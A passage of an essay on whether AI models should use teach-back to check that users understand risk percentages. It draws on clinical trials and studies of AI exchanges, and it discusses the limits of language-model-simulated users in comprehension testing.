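Most of these trials also combined teach-back with other help, such as pictures, plain language or a dosing syringe, so the benefit may not all come from teach-back. One trial of 85 people came closer to isolating the effect of teach-back. Everyone learned from visual aids how much toothpaste to put on a child's brush, and half also did teach-back. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much toothpaste they used afterwards. Şenol and colleagues also cite a 2026 meta-analysis of studies with adults, which found no consistent effect on knowledge.

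Teach-back may have little to improve in an easy task like measuring toothpaste, but a percentage is more confusing. The reviews also measured whether people know more after teach-back, but an assistant can use it more immediately to find misunderstandings. If the man replies that his knee will hurt a third of the time, his answer reveals a mistake that the assistant would otherwise have missed. A developer can test whether the assistant's second explanation works better than its first by randomly adding teach-back to some conversations and asking the comprehension questions at the end of all of them.

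A user who has misread a percentage has no reason to object to it, so silence doesn't show that the user understood. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from an AI. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on. Biswas and Lin label this "accepting", but they point out that it doesn't reveal what people privately believe.

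The main objection to teach-back, shared by many doctors, is that it can sound like a school test. The American Academy of Family Physicians describes a study in which 100 patients watched two videos, one with teach-back and one in which the doctor asked, "Do you understand?" They strongly preferred the teach-back video. This is reassuring about the wording, but the patients were watching somebody else, and both doctors checked understanding in some way. Teach-back can also be awkward for the person asking. *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, based on interviews with 18 healthcare professionals and four managers, reports that some staff felt insecure when it seemed unnatural.

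People may be less patient with an AI assistant than with a doctor. Someone who asks whether to take an umbrella and has to explain the forecast back will probably close the app. An assistant should therefore ask users to explain a number back only when a misreading could do serious harm and they seem about to act on it, for instance by choosing a date for surgery. It should ask only once. If a man told he has a 35% chance of needing another operation just repeats the number, the assistant can say, "About 65 of every 100 men in this group never need another operation."

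If a user has already revealed a misunderstanding, for example by asking "So I'll be in pain a third of the time?", the model doesn't need to ask a question to test understanding and should correct the mistake.

### What studies of AI answers have measured

The 2025–2026 studies closest to testing whether people understand an AI's percentages measured something else. *When Should I Trust This?*, for example, explored what people thought the number meant only in its eight interviews.

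Research on consent to medical treatment comes closer because it sometimes tests what patients know. The angiography trial did, and it is good evidence that asking an AI questions can help people understand risks. But a patient can know that angiography sometimes causes bleeding without knowing whether "1%" refers to patients, procedures or hospitals. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* also describes a simulated consultation with GPT-4, after which 86% of participants considered the information clear and 71% felt sufficiently informed. Both figures measure how people felt, which AHRQ warns against relying on.

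### Simulated users

Users simulated by a language model can't replace the 380 people in this test, even though recruiting people costs money, because the test has to measure how often real readers misunderstand the probabilities. A model told to act as "a 55-year-old who is bad at maths" will produce whatever mistakes it associates with such a person. Its training data may also include the published rain studies, in which case reproducing their results would prove little.

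There is evidence that such imitations are too uniform. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that when ChatGPT played American survey respondents, its answers were fairly close to the real ones on average but varied too little. Variation matters most in a comprehension test, which aims to find the minority who read a sentence differently. Newer models may imitate people better, but a developer would have to show this by comparing simulated answers with unpublished answers from real people.

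A developer can still use a model to prepare the test, by asking it to look for a second defensible answer to each question or to answer the questions without seeing the assistant's reply. If the model chooses the correct options without the reply, the wording of the questions is probably giving them away, and it is cheaper to fix the wording before paying 380 people.
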